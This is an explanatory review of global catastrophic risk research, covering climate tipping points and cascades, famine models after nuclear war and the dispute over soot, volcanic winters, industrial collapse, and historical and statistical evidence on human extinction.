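Warming could also trigger other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. Kemp and colleagues compared a map of extreme heat around 2070 with an index of fragile states and found a "striking overlap". They also marked the capitals of nuclear powers and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The map identifies places of concern, but it uses fragility scores from 2021, and a country can become much more or less stable in 50 years. Kemp and colleagues describe the relationship between climate and conflict as complicated and say climate is only "possibly" a risk factor.

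The third route Kemp and colleagues describe is a risk cascade. A heatwave might ruin harvests in several countries, whose governments then ban food exports. Prices rise elsewhere, poor importers cannot pay their debts, and banks fail. No single part of this chain has to be catastrophic. Kemp and colleagues expect such a failure to begin in one region and spread, rather than strike everywhere at once. Other countries would then have some time to help, but they could also make things worse by hoarding food.

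Finally, a hotter climate, like damaged ecosystems, could make it harder to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, meaning a risk that stays dormant until conditions change. A country that can no longer grow enough food may live well on imports for decades, then starve when a war stops trade. This is probably their strongest argument for studying climate change as part of a larger catastrophe, because it does not require warming to bring down a healthy society. However, the probability of disaster then depends heavily on the probability of the other shock.

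ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill both consider the *direct* risk of human extinction from climate change very low. *Climate Endgame* does not contradict them, since most of the routes it describes are indirect, and it gives no probability for any of them.

### Two billion people in extreme heat

*Climate Endgame* projects that around 2 billion people could be living in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070. About 30 million people live in such places now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. These places currently cover 0.8% of the world's land.

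The team combined temperatures from nine climate models with a projection of where people will live. They used the emissions scenario SSP3-7.0, in which the world warms about 2.8°C by around 2070. In the matching population projection, birth rates stay high in many poor countries and the world has more than 12 billion people by the end of the century.

Both assumptions now look pessimistic. SSP3-7.0 produces more warming than any of the new scenarios. Under the Medium scenario, warming would not reach 2.8°C until shortly before 2100, and the world's population would peak at 10.1 billion around 2080. The heat shown in the team's map could therefore still occur under current policies, but it would come about a generation later and affect fewer people.

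The projection measures how many people would be exposed to extreme heat, which is survivable in some conditions. Khartoum, the capital of Sudan, already averages about 30°C, and millions of people have lived there with water from the Nile. Survival is much harder for farm labourers who have to work outdoors in humid heat without reliable electricity. The projection is strong evidence that warming could make life far more dangerous for a large share of humanity, but it does not predict how many people would die or move away, or whether their governments would fall.

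### Critics of *Climate Endgame*

In a letter published later in 2022, Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie argued that catastrophic climate risks should be "neither understated nor overstated". They supported research on catastrophes but objected to the emphasis on high-emission scenarios, which they considered implausible and already over-represented in climate science. Kemp and colleagues replied that catastrophic risks were "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

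Thousands of studies have used the highest-emission scenarios, often because a large change is easier to detect in a model, but few have examined what such warming would do to societies. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues cite an analysis which found that IPCC reports mention warming of 3°C or above less often than its likelihood warrants. They also cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 9% of which discussed more extreme effects or wider risks such as famine and conflict. Researchers could easily be using extreme-emission scenarios too often while still studying catastrophe too little.

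The critics were right about which emissions are plausible, and the new scenarios are much closer to their view. But Kemp and colleagues also argued that moderate emissions could lead to extreme warming if the climate proved more sensitive than expected. This still holds. Under current policies, for example, there is a one-in-four chance of warming exceeding 4°C by 2150.

There is less evidence about whether research on worst cases frightens people into giving up. Kemp and colleagues say studies of hopeful and fearful messages have had mixed results. They hope research on worst cases will spur governments to act, as they believe work on nuclear winter did in the 1980s. An exaggerated warning could do harm by persuading people that nothing they do will help.

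### Tipping cascades and the Atlantic circulation

A tipping cascade occurs when one part of the climate system passes a threshold and makes another more likely to do the same. Suppose an ice sheet has a 20% chance of tipping, and an ocean current has a 30% chance if the ice sheet tips and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The chance that both tip is then 6%, compared with 2% if the current's chance were 10% either way. Such a link can raise the risk considerably even if a cascade is neither inevitable nor fast. Some ice sheets would take centuries or longer to melt after passing their thresholds.

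The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) could be part of such a cascade. It carries warm, salty water north near the surface. As the water cools, it becomes denser, sinks near Greenland and in the Nordic Seas, and flows back south at depth. Rain and melting ice dilute the surface water, which makes it lighter and less likely to sink. The circulation then slows and brings less salt north, so the water becomes lighter still. Past some point, this feedback could shut the circulation down.

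Meltwater from Greenland could weaken the AMOC, which would shift tropical rains, including those that feed the Amazon. But a weaker AMOC would also cool the air around Greenland and slow the melting there, so researchers have to account for stabilising links as well as dangerous ones.

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about the danger of a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). In one, Jonathan Baker and colleagues tested 34 climate models with extreme levels of greenhouse gases or large amounts of added fresh water. The AMOC weakened in the models but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, and water had to sink somewhere to replace it. Baker's team concluded that a collapse this century was unlikely.

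Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations of the Atlantic overturning circulation that continue to 2300 or 2500. In every simulation with very high emissions, and in some with intermediate or low emissions, the flow eventually fell below 6 million cubic metres per second, from about 17 million today. The deep mixing that drives the sinking broke down around the middle of this century, but the circulation took decades longer to fade.

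These results conflict less than they seem to, because the AMOC could pass a point of no return before 2100 and shut down after 2100. One team may also count a weak, shallow flow as a shutdown while the other counts it as survival. Drijfhout's very high emissions runs use SSP5-8.5, so the shutdowns at lower emissions are more worrying. Models may also overstate the AMOC's stability. In October 2024, 44 climate scientists warned the Nordic governments that the risk had been greatly underestimated.

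An AMOC shutdown would probably affect north-west Europe most. René van Westen and Michiel Baatsen calculated in 2025 that a one-in-ten-year cold spell could bring London close to −20°C if the AMOC collapsed under moderate global warming. For farmers, lack of rain could matter more than cold. In a 2020 study of Great Britain, Paul Ritchie and colleagues estimated that the share of land suitable for crops would fall from 32% to 7%, mostly because of drier summers. Irrigation could keep much of that land suitable, but it would cost more than the extra crops were worth.

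The *Global Tipping Points Report* of 2023 warned that an AMOC collapse on top of global warming could remove about half the world's area suitable for wheat and maize. A sudden loss would be a global food emergency. Over 50 or 100 years, farmers could change crops, and some land further south or east might become more useful. Estimates of suitable land do not show how much food people would grow or who could afford it.

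### Derailment risk

Climate shocks may also weaken societies' ability to prevent further warming. Laurie Laybourn, Joseph Evans and James Dyke called this "derailment risk" in 2023. A government that spends heavily on rebuilding after floods has less money for clean energy. Food shortages and migration may help politicians who oppose international cooperation. Emissions then stay high, which leads to more shocks.

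Some recent events fit this account. In November 2026 Climate Action Tracker found that climate action had essentially stalled for five years, with the United States, Canada and New Zealand reversing some policies. Disasters worsened over the same period, including a European summer in which more than 50,000 people died. But the group blames the stall on governments' choices and their support for fossil fuels. To demonstrate derailment, researchers would have to show that the disasters themselves caused governments to do less.

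Shocks can also have the opposite effect. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, strengthened the case for renewable energy by exposing the danger of relying on imported fuel. Van Vuuren and colleagues include a similar response in one of their scenarios, in which governments eventually act because of visible climate damage and cheaper technology. Both responses are plausible, and the same country could respond one way to a bad harvest and the other way to an oil shortage.

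### Where physical projection ends

The scenarios that drive climate models deliberately leave out the effects of climate change on farming, economic growth and society. Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that other researchers will use the results to estimate those effects, so including them at the start would count them twice. The models that produce the scenarios also cannot represent the full range of harm. The world in the High scenario therefore keeps burning fossil fuels until 2100 as if warming of more than 3°C had not damaged its economy. If warming caused a global collapse in 2070, emissions would probably fall sharply, and the scenario would overestimate them for the last 30 years of the century.

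Each step from emissions to collapse depends more on human decisions than the one before it.

| Step | What researchers have modelled | What remains mostly conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| From emissions to temperature | Warming under each scenario, with probabilities | Which path people will follow, and some cloud and carbon feedbacks |
| From temperature to local hazards | Heat, rainfall, drought and sea level | When tipping points will occur |
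| From hazards to harvests and health | Crop yields, exposure to heat and some causes of death | How well people will adapt, and the effect of several hazards at once |
| From local harm to national crises | Average economic losses, and statistical links with conflict | Financial panics, mass migration and state failure |
| From national crises to global collapse | Diagrams of possible cascades | How far crises would spread, and what would stop them |

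*Climate Endgame* includes one of these diagrams, with arrows for links that amplify or dampen a crisis. The diagram doesn't quantify the strength of the links, so nobody can use it to calculate how often a drought would end in collapse rather than a few bad years. Kemp and colleagues also cite a study that mapped evidence from 41 studies on how climate change and food shortages affect deaths, conflict and emigration. Evidence for individual links is useful, but a link that holds in one country during a mild drought may be much stronger or weaker in a world 4°C warmer.

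Kemp and colleagues suggest adapting the complex models that economists built to understand the 2007–08 financial crisis, and using them to run standard disaster scenarios, including bans on food exports. Researchers could then see which countries would run short of essential goods, and how much difference it would make if their neighbours kept trading. They would still have to assume how frightened governments behave, but they could vary those assumptions and see which ones lead to collapse.

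## Models of sudden food and infrastructure loss

In 2022 Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States and its allies would kill about 360 million people directly and leave more than 5 billion without food by the end of the following year.

Most models in which a disaster kills billions involve a sudden loss of food or infrastructure. Explosions, storms and heatwaves mainly harm the people they reach, but everyone needs food, and the world stores only a few months' supply of grain. Farming is also concentrated. According to *Multi-hazard exposure and vulnerability drive rising agricultural risk in global breadbasket regions*, a handful of regions grew 56% of the world's wheat and 73% of its soybeans in 2012, though only 38% of its rice.

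### From a shock to a death toll

To estimate deaths from a famine on this scale, researchers have to link several models, and each link requires an assumption. The table follows the sequence Xia and colleagues used.

| Link | What Xia and colleagues assumed | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| War to soot | 5 to 150 million tonnes of soot, depending on the war | How much burns, and how high the smoke rises |
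| Soot to weather | One climate model, with a war in mid-May | How quickly rain removes the soot |
| Weather to harvests | Models of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, with their average loss applied to all other crops | Hardier crops and new farmland, or killing frosts and fertiliser shortages |
| Stocks | People eat all stored food in the first year | Rationing |
| Trade | Every country stops trading food | Continued trade or aid |
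| Food to deaths | In each country, as many people as possible get 1,911 kilocalories a day and the rest get nothing | Unequal sharing, disease and violence |

Uncertainty accumulates along the chain. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review commissioned by the US Congress, identifies the fires near the start and human behaviour at the end as among the least certain parts.

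### Simultaneous harvest failure

The best-known estimate of simultaneous harvest failure is for maize. In *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks* (2018), Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues estimated the chance that the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine would all lose more than 10% of their maize in the same year. They put it at practically zero in today's climate, 7% with 2°C of global warming and 86% with 4°C.

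These four countries account for 87% of the world's maize *exports*. Kemp and colleagues mistakenly give this figure as the countries' share of production. The four largest producers, with China in place of Ukraine, grow 68% of the world's maize, and their chances of a joint loss are almost the same, at 6% and 87%.

Tigchelaar and colleagues worked out how maize yields responded to weather between 1980 and 2008. Warmth helps maize up to about 29°C, and hotter days damage it. They then added 2°C or 4°C of global warming to past weather and calculated the yields in each country's most productive area. They assumed that weather in different regions varies independently, so the chance of losses in all four regions in the same year is close to the four separate chances multiplied together. At 2°C this is 0.69 × 0.39 × 0.50 × 0.52, or about 7%. If a climate pattern such as El Niño brought bad weather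 to several of these regions at once, simultaneous losses would be more common.

The 86% figure mostly reflects a gradual decline in harvests, not the chance of a sudden shock, because the team measured losses against average yields in 1999–2008. With 4°C of warming, the *average* American harvest would be 46% smaller, Argentina's 29% smaller and Brazil's 19% smaller, so a loss of more than 10% would be normal. Governments would have decades of warning, and under current policies there is only about a 3% chance of 4°C by 2100. The 7% figure for 2°C is therefore more relevant to this century, and closer to an estimate of the chance of a sudden shock.

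The calculation also leaves out new heat-tolerant crop varieties, changes in rainfall and the effect of extra carbon dioxide on growth. Heat-tolerant varieties could make a large difference, but Tigchelaar and colleagues report that breeders have made only modest progress so far.

A 10% loss in the four largest producing countries would remove about 7% of the world's maize, far too little by itself to starve a quarter of humanity. Much of the world's maize goes to animals. Poor importers could still suffer badly, especially if exporters panicked. Between 2006 and 2008 the price of maize rose by 83%, and about a ninth of that rise came from governments restricting exports or encouraging imports.

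Newer studies examine drought. *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production* cites an analysis of weather from 1961 to 2016, in which the yearly chance of harmful conditions in every major maize region at once rose from 0.8% to 1.1%. *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events* (Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua, 2026) uses projected soil moisture in six maize regions to estimate the chance of years in which the total area in drought exceeds the previous record by at least 5%. With intermediate emissions, the chance of at least one such year is about 28% by 2055 and 52% by 2099, though estimates for 2099 range from 32% to 80% across individual climate models.

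In about 73% of these global record years, several regions had fairly bad droughts at the same time, but no region had a record-shattering one. A government that prepares only for its own worst drought could therefore still run short of food. Li and colleagues found little or no increase in drought in Argentina, China and India, which might be able to supply other regions.

*Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes* estimates how dry the soil in breadbaskets will become, not how much food will be lost. Irrigation could save some harvests, and heat could make others worse. Climate models disagree about how much the soil will dry at a given temperature, so the paper compares the best and worst cases at 2°C as well as the average.

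### Famine after a nuclear war

If nuclear weapons set cities on fire, the fires could merge into firestorms, which draw in surrounding air and send smoke high into the atmosphere. Soot in the smoke absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which can lift the soot higher. Once the soot is above the weather, rain cannot wash it out, so it can spread around the world and stay there for years.

Xia and colleagues calculated the effects of six amounts of soot from a nuclear war. With 5 million tonnes, cropland would cool by up to 1.5°C and the main crops would provide 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, cropland would cool by up to 14.8°C, and crop production would fall by around 90% three to four years after the war.

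| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Size of each (kilotons of TNT) | People killed directly | People without food at the end of year 2 | Share of population without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
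| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, with attacks on China too. The percentages are shares of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010. The last three scenarios pass the 25% threshold for a global catastrophe, but none would from direct deaths alone.

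The widely quoted figure of "more than 2 billion" deaths from an India–Pakistan war comes from the larger scenarios. One of these assumes 500 weapons, although the two countries probably have fewer than 400 warheads between them today. The US–Russia scenario is also large compared with the National Academies' proposed baseline of 2,000 warheads for a major war. The National Academies consider a country more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it.

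### The dispute over soot

Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the world substantially, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. One team, from universities and a civilian research centre, predicted that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cause a nuclear winter, while another, from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, did not. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares their work and attributes their opposite conclusions to how they modelled the fires and the soot.

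Earlier researchers had assumed that 100 small weapons would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. For *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), the Los Alamos team, led by Jon Reisner, simulated the fires. These produced a little over 3 million tonnes of soot, but only about 6% of it, or 0.2 million tonnes, reached the stratosphere. Rain would soon remove most of the rest, so the team found much less cooling and no nuclear winter. When they put 5 million tonnes high in the atmosphere in their own climate model, the results were similar to those of the earlier researchers.

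Critics from the Rutgers group replied that Los Alamos had simulated an area with too little fuel for a firestorm. The simulation also used dry air. When water vapour in a plume condenses, it releases heat that carries the smoke higher. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found in 2022 that a firestorm plume needs this heat to reach the stratosphere, and that dry-air simulations are unsuitable for modelling its rise. This is a serious weakness in the low estimate. But moisture can also wash soot out of the air, and the National Academies list this as a major unknown.

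*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* used a third approach, modelling individual fire plumes in detail and then passing their soot to a global climate model. The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory team also found that intense fires send a much larger share of their soot into the stratosphere. The climate effect therefore depends heavily on whether modern cities would burn as Hamburg did in 1943 and Hiroshima did in 1945. Modern cities contain more concrete and different materials, and we do not know how well collapsed buildings would burn.

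Real fires can only partly test these models. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose high into the stratosphere, which supports the theory that soot rises by absorbing sunlight. But those fires put at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot there, and they cannot show what a burning city would do. The firestorms of the Second World War were too few to produce cooling that scientists could distinguish from normal variation.

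The results also depend on the climate model. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (2025), Cheung, Kushner and colleagues simulated the release of 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot with a Canadian climate model. More than two-thirds of the soot stayed low in the atmosphere and was gone within a year. With 12 million tonnes, the world was about 0.4°C warmer than normal in the first northern summer, before a lasting cooling set in. The model represents the stratosphere only coarsely, so its estimate of how long soot would stay there may be wrong, but the result is a good reason not to rely on any single model.

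Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons influences their research. Many of the university scientists also have a political aim, since they believe a first strike is less credible if it would ruin the attacker's own climate, but neither group's motives are evidence of how high the smoke would rise.

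The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible. It recommended that several teams run the same scenarios and compare results. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. Until then, the case for a severe winter is much stronger for a large war than for one with 100 small weapons, because thousands of weapons could produce dangerous cooling even if the fires sent up much less soot than Xia and colleagues assumed. But even for a full-scale war, the amount of soot is uncertain. In 1990, Richard Turco and colleagues estimated that the fires might emit between 20 and 290 million tonnes.

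### Volcanic winters

Large volcanic eruptions can also block sunlight, mainly with droplets of sulphuric acid. The droplets usually fall out of the atmosphere within a few years, sooner than high-altitude soot would. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, crops failed as far away as New England, where farmers sold livestock they could no longer feed.

Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani estimated in 2022 that an eruption at least as large as Tambora has about a one-in-six chance of happening this century. That is a high probability for a global food shock, though Tambora cooled the climate less than any of the war scenarios Xia and colleagues modelled. Eruptions on the scale of Toba, about 74,000 years ago, would be far more dangerous, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that they happen only once every 60,000 to 6 million years. An eruption would leave most of the world's farms,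 factories and ports intact, so countries would be better able to help each other than after a nuclear war.

### Trade, livestock and emergency foods

An end to food trade would cause a famine even without a war. Xia and colleagues calculate that if every country had relied on its own normal harvest in 2010, the world could have supported only 94.8% of its people. The other 5% are about 350 million people, more than the 255 million who would go unsupported in the smallest war scenario. The war figure is lower because it assumes that people eat half the grain normally fed to animals. If countries shared food evenly in the same war scenario, everyone would have enough, even if livestock were fed as usual.

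The climate effects of 47 million tonnes of soot could lead to 2.5 billion deaths or to none. Everyone could survive if countries shared their food equally, households wasted nothing, and people ate all the crops now fed to animals. Sharing on that scale is very unlikely, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 even though the world produced enough food for everyone. But partial cooperation could save hundreds of millions of lives, so the death toll depends on political choices as much as on the climate.

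Feeding crops to people instead of livestock helps most where farmers grow a lot of animal feed. With 16 million tonnes of soot, the calories available in the United States would fall by 46% if farmers kept feeding livestock as usual, but by only 0.5% if half of the feed went to people. In China, the same change would only reduce the fall from 47% to 41%. Rationing could make stored food last into the second year, but only if governments started almost immediately.

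None of this would be enough with 150 million tonnes of soot, which would cut the world's food supply by about 77%. By a rough calculation, even perfect sharing would then feed only about a third of the population at the minimum ration. More people could survive only on food that does not depend on normal harvests. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* presents balanced diets made from such emergency foods. Possible sources include seaweed, simple greenhouses, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. In 2024 Morgan Rivers and colleagues modelled a severe loss of sunlight and concluded that such adaptations, together with continued trade, could prevent much of the famine.

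These studies show that mass starvation is not inevitable, but most emergency foods need factories, fuel or transport. Xia and colleagues doubt that people could make all the changes in time for the second year. A war that destroyed refineries and ports would make those changes harder.

Some countries might be able to feed themselves. Australia does well in the model because it relies heavily on wheat, which the cold would harm less there. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could live on frost-resistant crops if all its trade ended. Refugees from hungrier places would probably arrive in both countries.

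### Losing electricity and industry

Farmers could also lose much of their harvest without any loss of sunlight. A severe solar storm, a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a very large cyberattack or a deadly enough pandemic could cut off electricity across a wide area. Without power and fuel, factories would stop making fertiliser and pesticides, and farmers could not run tractors or irrigation pumps.

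*Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* estimates the effects of partial shortages. If farmers everywhere lost half of all their inputs, the world's maize harvest would fall by more than 25%, and if they lost three-quarters, it would fall by nearly 40%. Wheat production would fall by 15% if farmers lost a quarter of their inputs and by 20% if they lost half, so the first cuts would reduce the harvest most. Poorer regions would lose less because their farmers already use few inputs.

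In 2024, Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues modelled a global loss of industry. They estimated that yields of the main crops would fall by 15–37% in the first year, while farmers used up their stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, and by 35–48% after that. These losses are similar to those in the largest India–Pakistan scenario. But yields would stay low until people rebuilt the factories or learned to farm well without them, rather than recovering as soot cleared and sunlight returned.

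Such a disaster could kill far more people than the crop losses suggest, because food still has to reach the cities. A country with half its normal harvest might have enough grain for everyone but be unable to mill it, transport it or pump clean water. Yield models cannot estimate how many people would die this way, so they neither establish nor rule out a death toll above 25%.

Xia and colleagues leave shortages of fuel and fertiliser out of their nuclear war scenarios, so their figures could be too low as well as too high. For illustration, if cold halved a harvest and these shortages cut the remainder by 40%, 30% of the normal crop would be left. The combined loss might be smaller, since a crop stunted by cold benefits less from fertiliser.

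### Why a famine is not an extinction

In the model, about 1.4 billion people would still have enough to eat at the end of the second year, even with 150 million tonnes of soot and no food trade. A larger war or a longer winter could leave fewer. But as people died, the remaining harvest would feed a larger share of the survivors, and conditions in Australia or on a well-stocked coast would be very different from those in Moscow or Chicago.

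The model does not cover the rest of the cold decade, when disease, fighting or broken supply lines could kill many of those survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly but expect it to severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats.

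## Evidence on whether humans would survive

A catastrophe such as a nuclear winter would cause human extinction only if it killed everyone or left so few survivors that they later died out. Researchers cannot observe how likely either outcome is, so they rely on evidence from past epidemics, the long survival of the human lineage, and estimates of what small groups of survivors would need.

### Three stages of an extinction

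*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages. A disaster must start, grow until it does severe damage worldwide, and then either kill everyone or leave survivors who cannot last. People can try to stop it at each stage, through prevention, response and resilience respectively. For example, an engineered virus might never leave the laboratory. If it did, quarantine might contain it, and if quarantine failed, the virus might still miss a few remote islands.

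The chance of extinction from a given disaster is therefore a product of three chances:

p = c × g × e.

Here c is the chance that the disaster happens, g is the chance that it then becomes a global catastrophe, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Suppose c is 50% and g is 20%, which gives a 10% chance of global collapse. If e is 0.1%, the chance of extinction is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. (The formula from Sienicki and Sienicki covers more than this one, because it also counts collapses from which humanity never recovers.)

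Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe several ways a global catastrophe could lead to human extinction. It could reach everywhere at once, like a poison that fills the atmosphere. People could carry it with them, like a virus with a long incubation period. Attackers could hunt down survivors. Or some people could survive the catastrophe but die out later, because the environment was too damaged to grow food or because they had lost an ability they would eventually need. For example, a small population without industry might live well for a thousand years, then die out in a disaster that an advanced society could have prevented.

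The value of e depends on what caused the catastrophe. A war that ruins farming across the northern hemisphere and a disease that has reached every continent might kill the same number of people in the first year, but the war would leave many more places where people could live safely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave out interactions between the stages. For instance, travel restrictions in a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

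### Records of mass death

The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed between a third and a half of its people within about five years. One estimate of the worldwide toll is 122 million, or 27% of everyone alive, which would put it above the 25% death threshold for a global catastrophe. That estimate is very uncertain because historians have few reliable counts from Asia.

Most European governments survived the plague. England's Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold down wages, which were rising because so many workers had died, and English armies were soon fighting in France again. The population took more than two centuries to return to its earlier level, but England did not collapse by Tainter's definition. This is good evidence that a state can lose a third of its people without collapsing. However, most of the survivors were farmers, who still had their fields and tools and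 now had more land each. A modern country that lost a third of its power engineers and lorry drivers might find it harder to adapt.

The losses in the Americas after 1492 were much worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate by Alexander Koch and colleagues that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population after Europeans arrived, which would have reduced it from about 60 million to 6 million in roughly a century. The population as a whole survived, and tens of millions of indigenous people live in the Americas today, but many smaller peoples disappeared altogether. Humanity's survival after a 90% loss would depend on having many separate groups, because some would probably die out.

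We can learn less from the Americas about whether institutions would survive, because conquest came with the disease. Smallpox killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac in 1520. The Aztecs chose a successor and defended their capital until the Spanish and their local allies captured it in August 1521, so their government kept working during the epidemic. Colonists later seized land, forced people to work, and moved many into crowded settlements where disease spread easily. Conquest and colonial rule added to the deaths and destroyed states that might have outlived the epidemics.

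Survivors of a global collapse would not face outside conquerors, as Indigenous Americans did after European contact, so their prospects would be better in that respect. But the deaths in the Americas came in waves over several generations, so that case may understate the danger of a sudden collapse. If 90% of people died in a single year, the survivors would have far less time to pass on skills or reorganise.

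The 1918 influenza killed at most about 5% of the world's population, and governments, railways and farms kept working. This shows that industrial societies can absorb a loss of that size, but not how they would cope with one five or ten times larger.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. Among other species, disease contributed to only 3.7% of known extinctions between 1500 and 2008. But they think a pandemic could plausibly contribute to human extinction alongside other disasters.

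### Near-extinctions in deep time

The most severe volcanic eruption of the past two million years occurred about 74,000 years ago at Toba, in what is now Indonesia. Some researchers once thought that the volcanic winter that followed nearly wiped out humanity, but more recent evidence makes this unlikely. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption. Sediment from Lake Malawi contains no sign of a severe volcanic winter in East Africa. Most great apes also show no genetic evidence of a population crash around that time, with eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans as possible exceptions.

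Some of these climate records average conditions over decades, so they could miss a brief catastrophe followed by a quick recovery. Even so, the Toba eruption is now better evidence that humans are resilient than that they nearly went extinct.

In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues used the genomes of 3,154 living people to infer that the breeding population of our ancestors fell to about 1,280 and stayed near that level from roughly 930,000 to 813,000 years ago. Yun Deng and colleagues argued in 2025 that this genetic bottleneck was probably a statistical artefact. If the bottleneck did happen, it shows that a population that small can survive for more than 100,000 years. It doesn't show that such populations usually survive, because those that died out left no descendants whose genomes could be studied.

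Fossils of other species are less prone to this bias, because most of those species could have died out without preventing humans from evolving. Humans have a wide range, a large population and a varied diet, which generally make a species less likely to go extinct. They also have large bodies and long generations, which can increase the risk. After the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, very few land animals heavier than about 25 kg survived, and most of the exceptions were cold-blooded animals such as crocodiles, which can go a long time without food.

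Unlike dinosaurs, people can store grain, light fires and fish from boats. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, experts disagree about whether these abilities would be enough for humans to survive an impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Toby Ord thinks it would threaten human extinction, but others expect some populations to survive.

### A limit on natural extinction risk

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use how long humans have existed to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes, including undiscovered ones. They assume that the yearly risk is constant. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so they consider a risk that high almost impossible. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%, so the true risk is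 probably lower.

The limit is ten times lower for the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old. By the same 10% standard, the yearly risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

That lower figure is easy to misread, because most species in the genus, including the Neanderthals, died out. The figure for our own species alone is about 1 in 870 a century. The fossil record gives some support to the lower figure, since a typical species of human or close human relative lasted about 970,000 years, after correction for gaps in the record. Asteroid impacts and eruptions large enough to threaten extinction are also rarer than the limits allow.

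This method may suffer from survivorship bias. If it always took 200,000 years to develop science, every species that looked into its own past would find a history at least that long, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much difference this could make. In a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, so they would find a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of safety, provided that science could have arisen much earlier by chance.

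In the team's simplest model, the bias raised the limits by less than a factor of two, even when science was extremely unlikely to arise in any given year. The bias could be severe only if an early start was practically impossible. Archaeological evidence suggests an early start was possible, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago but did not become widespread in Europe and western Asia until about 45,000 years ago.

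Baum (2023), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects that deep history provides little insight into the present risk of global catastrophe from natural hazards. A solar storm would have done almost nothing to a band of foragers, but today one could cut off electricity to whole countries. Baum thinks the risks from natural pandemics, asteroids and comets, and space weather could be large, but establishing how large will take more research.

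Baum's objection is very strong for societal collapse, because for most of those 200,000 years there were no cities or states that could collapse. It is weaker for extinction. Modern people depend far more on infrastructure than their ancestors did, but there are more than a thousand times as many of them, they live on every continent, and many still grow their own food. If subsistence farming disappeared, humanity would lose some of that protection.

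Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions can make natural hazards worse. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. They suggest asking how much modern conditions would need to raise the risk of extinction. For natural disease to have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, the increase would need to be at least 14-fold, and perhaps 870-fold.

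The limit does not apply to dangers that people have created. President Kennedy estimated the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that year alone would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider possible. Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement and the one in a thousand is invented, but the example shows why a long history of surviving volcanoes is not evidence that the risk from nuclear weapons is low.

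### Rodriguez's three scenarios

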